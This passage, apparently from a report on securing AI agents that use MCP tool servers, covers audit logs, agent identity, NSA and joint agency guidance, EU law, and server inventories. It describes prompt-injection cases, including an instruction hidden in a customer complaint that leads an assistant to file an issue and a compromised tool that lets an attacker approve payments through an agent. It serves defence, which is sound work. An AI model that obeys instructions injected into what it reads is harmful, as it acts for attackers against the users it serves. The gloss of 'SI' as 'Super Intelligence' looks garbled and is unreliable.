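The record identifies the token without storing it, because a log of working tokens would be a target for theft. It contains the exact arguments, because a summary such as "created an issue" would not show that the customer's name had left the database. The list of what the model had read cannot establish the cause, but it narrows the possibilities to three texts.

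The investigator also needs those texts as they stood at the time, because an attacker may edit the complaint afterwards. The NSA suggests storing cryptographic hashes of results where feasible. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes, so it can confirm that a saved copy is genuine without putting the text in the log. It conceals short entries less well than long documents, because anyone who suspects that a calendar entry reads "cardiology, 9–12" can hash that phrase and compare the two hashes, unless the host mixes in a secret key.

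The NSA found that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves audit requirements to developers and that many servers record nothing or only minimal operational data. Logs can also be too large to use. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and other cybersecurity agencies, warns that long chains of reasoning and repetitive context can bury the useful signals. It recommends giving agents no write access to logs and having a person approve any request to delete one.

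### Actions under the user's name

The repository recorded that the sales manager created issue 212. That record would be identical in three quite different situations.

| What happened | Repository's record | What the host's record adds |
|---|---|---|
| The manager typed the issue | The manager created it | No tool call |
| The assistant interpreted "preparing" broadly | The manager created it | A tool call, after the model read an ordinary complaint |
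| An injection asked for the issue | The manager created it | A tool call, after the model read a complaint containing an instruction |

The host's record is enough to distinguish the first situation from the others, but someone has to read the complaint to distinguish the second from the third. If the employer has only the repository's log, the manager may have to answer for an attacker's action, or may falsely blame the assistant for a mistake the manager made.

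In a higher-stakes example from the joint guidance, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments with the agent's privileges. The logs look legitimate because they show a trusted agent doing its usual work. A separate identity for the agent would have let investigators see which activity to examine, though it would not have revealed the attack by itself. The agencies recommend giving every agent its own cryptographic identity, keeping a registry of approved agents and refusing any agent or key not in it.

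The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on how to do this in practice. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to build working examples with commercial products. The examples would let a company distinguish agents from people, link each agent to the user it acts for, and trace its actions. The project would mainly use existing standards, including OAuth, MCP and SPIFFE (a system for issuing cryptographic identities to programs).

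Much of the February 2026 paper consists of questions. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, how to make logs tamper-proof, and how to tie an agent's action to a person's authorization. They also ask whether a user who is allowed to see each of several records should be allowed to see an agent's summary of all of them, since facts that are harmless separately can support sensitive conclusions together. The first phase covers only agents inside organizations, not agents from untrusted outside sources.

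*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper, which Galluzzo co-wrote, drew more than 600 formal responses. In November, the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the project as soliciting comments. (NCCoE is the NIST centre in charge, and "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", its new term for AI.) NIST had published a summary of the comments but not the practice guide that is its intended final result, so a company that needs separate agent identities today has to design them itself.

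### The NSA's guidance of May 2026

The NSA (2026) released guidance on MCP on 20 May for organizations that use the protocol in high-stakes or production settings. Its central criticism is that MCP's security depends on the discipline of whoever implements it. Authorization is optional, many servers omit logins, and those with logins often don't separate permission to read a record from permission to delete it.

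The guidance cites the November 2025 specification, so the July 2026 revision has overtaken parts of it.

| The NSA's concern in May | Position since July |
|---|---|
| Servers can send requests to hosts | Only while handling a request from the host |
| An attacker can reuse a stolen session identifier | The new version has no protocol sessions, but servers must check who owns a state handle |
| An approved server can change unnoticed | The operator can still change the code behind it |
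| Developers decide what to log | Trace labels follow a standard, but operators still have to record the calls |

Most of the recommendations don't depend on the version. The NSA advises organizations to:

- choose servers that somebody still maintains, and review their code where possible;
- run a local server for private data and send outgoing traffic through a filter;
- check every argument against an expected format, range and context;
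- run each tool in a sandbox with only the access it needs;
- treat each tool's output as untrusted input to the next step;
- connect the logs to existing security monitoring;
- scan the network for servers that lack a login, have known flaws or run without approval.

Argument checks, sandboxes and local servers would have limited several attacks in this field, and a company can adopt them without other companies' cooperation. The NSA also recommends signing messages and adding expiry times so that an attacker cannot alter or replay them. This is harder because the software at both ends has to support it, and a company can't add signature checks to another company's server. Signatures also would not stop an injection, because a host following injected instructions would still sign the harmful call correctly.

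### The joint guidance of April 2026

Six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, including the NSA, wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It covers agents in general and recommends using them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

Taken literally, this rule would probably exclude the Thursday turn, in which the assistant read a customer's contract and complaints, and it would certainly exclude much of what companies already do with assistants. Yet the agencies still give detailed advice for high-impact actions, such as having a person approve them in addition to getting agreement among several agents. The rule is perhaps best understood as a starting point, since the agencies want organizations to begin with limited access and extend it as they learn how the agent behaves.

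The agencies advise a system's designers or operators to decide when an action needs a person's approval, rather than leave that decision to the agent. They also advise organizations to define legal accountability and ownership of risk in their policies. The agencies do not specify how to divide responsibility between a host's developer and an employer, so companies have to settle that in their contracts.

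The agencies recommend handling agents within existing security programmes instead of creating a separate discipline. This approach suits the flaws that Akamai and Mohiuddin found, which any competent review of web software should catch. It helps less with injection, for which the agencies recommend filters that they expect to be only partly effective.

### Binding duties in the European Union

Neither the NSA's guidance nor the joint guidance is law, but a contract can require an employer to follow them, and a court might consider them when judging whether the employer took reasonable care.

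The most immediate EU duty comes from the GDPR, which requires appropriate security for personal data. A controller that learns of a breach must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. This applies whether an attacker used an injection, a stolen token or an unchecked database name.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices supplied commercially in the EU. Under the Act's timetable, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of either, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A researcher's demonstration of a flaw does not trigger this duty unless an attacker has also exploited it.

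The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to ship products with secure default settings, take care when using other people's components, and repair vulnerabilities without delay. They will also have to publish information about the flaws they fix, so they could not normally patch a flaw silently, as happened with OpenCode. The duty of care over components would matter in the OX dispute, because a company selling a product built on the MCP SDK could not avoid responsibility by blaming the SDK.

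The Act has large gaps for tool servers. A programmer who publishes one without commercial activity is not a manufacturer under the Act. Organizations that support open-source software for commercial use have lighter duties, and the foundation that looks after MCP might be such an organization. A server that runs only on its operator's machines generally falls outside the Act unless it is a necessary part of a product from the same manufacturer. The Act would therefore not cover many of the remote services that an assistant connects to.

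The AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by their use. Reading a calendar or filing an issue does not make an assistant high-risk, but ranking job applicants probably would. Providers of high-risk systems will have to build in automatic logging, human oversight and protection against attacks, and employers that use these systems will have to keep the logs for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties, so they do not apply yet.

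The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models already apply. Developers of the most capable models must test them against attacks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These rules apply to the company that trains the assistant's model, so they do not require the developer of a calendar's tool server to add a login.

### Inventory, approved servers and revocation

An employer can't revoke the access of a server it doesn't know about. The NSA recommends an inventory of every agent and tool, with its version, patch history and known security concerns. To support revocation, the inventory should also list the owner of each connection and the credentials each server holds.

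Ordinary software inventories miss many tool servers. When an agent starts one through npx, it isn't listed as an installed application, and the launch looks to security software like a trusted program fetching a public package. Glow concludes that such servers are visible only on the employee's machine. The employer therefore has to read the hosts' configuration files there as well as scan the network.

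An approved-server list prevents attacks that approval prompts cannot. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes servers that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges. Before the agent made its first tool call, they started programs that stole data and tampered with the clipboard, so a user who reviewed every call would have been too late to prevent the attack. A list helps only if software blocks unlisted servers from starting. Somebody also has to review each entry, since nine of the eleven registries that OX tried accepted its malicious test submission.

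Approving one version of a server may also leave some of its code free to change. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes a server at Corelight, a network-security company, that ran with 15 different sets of components in five weeks while its version number stayed the same. The configuration fixed the server's release but not the roughly 60 packages it depended on. The launcher chose versions of those packages again whenever it rebuilt the installation. Of the 35 servers that Corelight reviewed, 23 had a similar weakness in their recommended installation methods.

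Corelight then froze five servers. It locked each one to an exact version of its source code, installed every component once from a list with cryptographic hashes, turned off update checks and launched the installed copy directly. Over two weeks the servers started 457 times, and their components matched the original list every time. Like ordinary pinning, freezing means that servers miss updates. One server already had 40 packages older than those the launcher would have installed that day. James Lagermann, who led the work, checks the servers he maintains for known flaws every night. An employer that cannot do something similar should approve fewer servers.

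To withdraw a server, the employer has to stop hosts from starting it, revoke its OAuth grants and cancel any API keys at the services that issued them. Removing the server from the approved list only stops hosts from starting it, so anyone who has copied its credentials can still use them. The joint guidance recommends credentials that expire when a job is complete, which would leave fewer to revoke.
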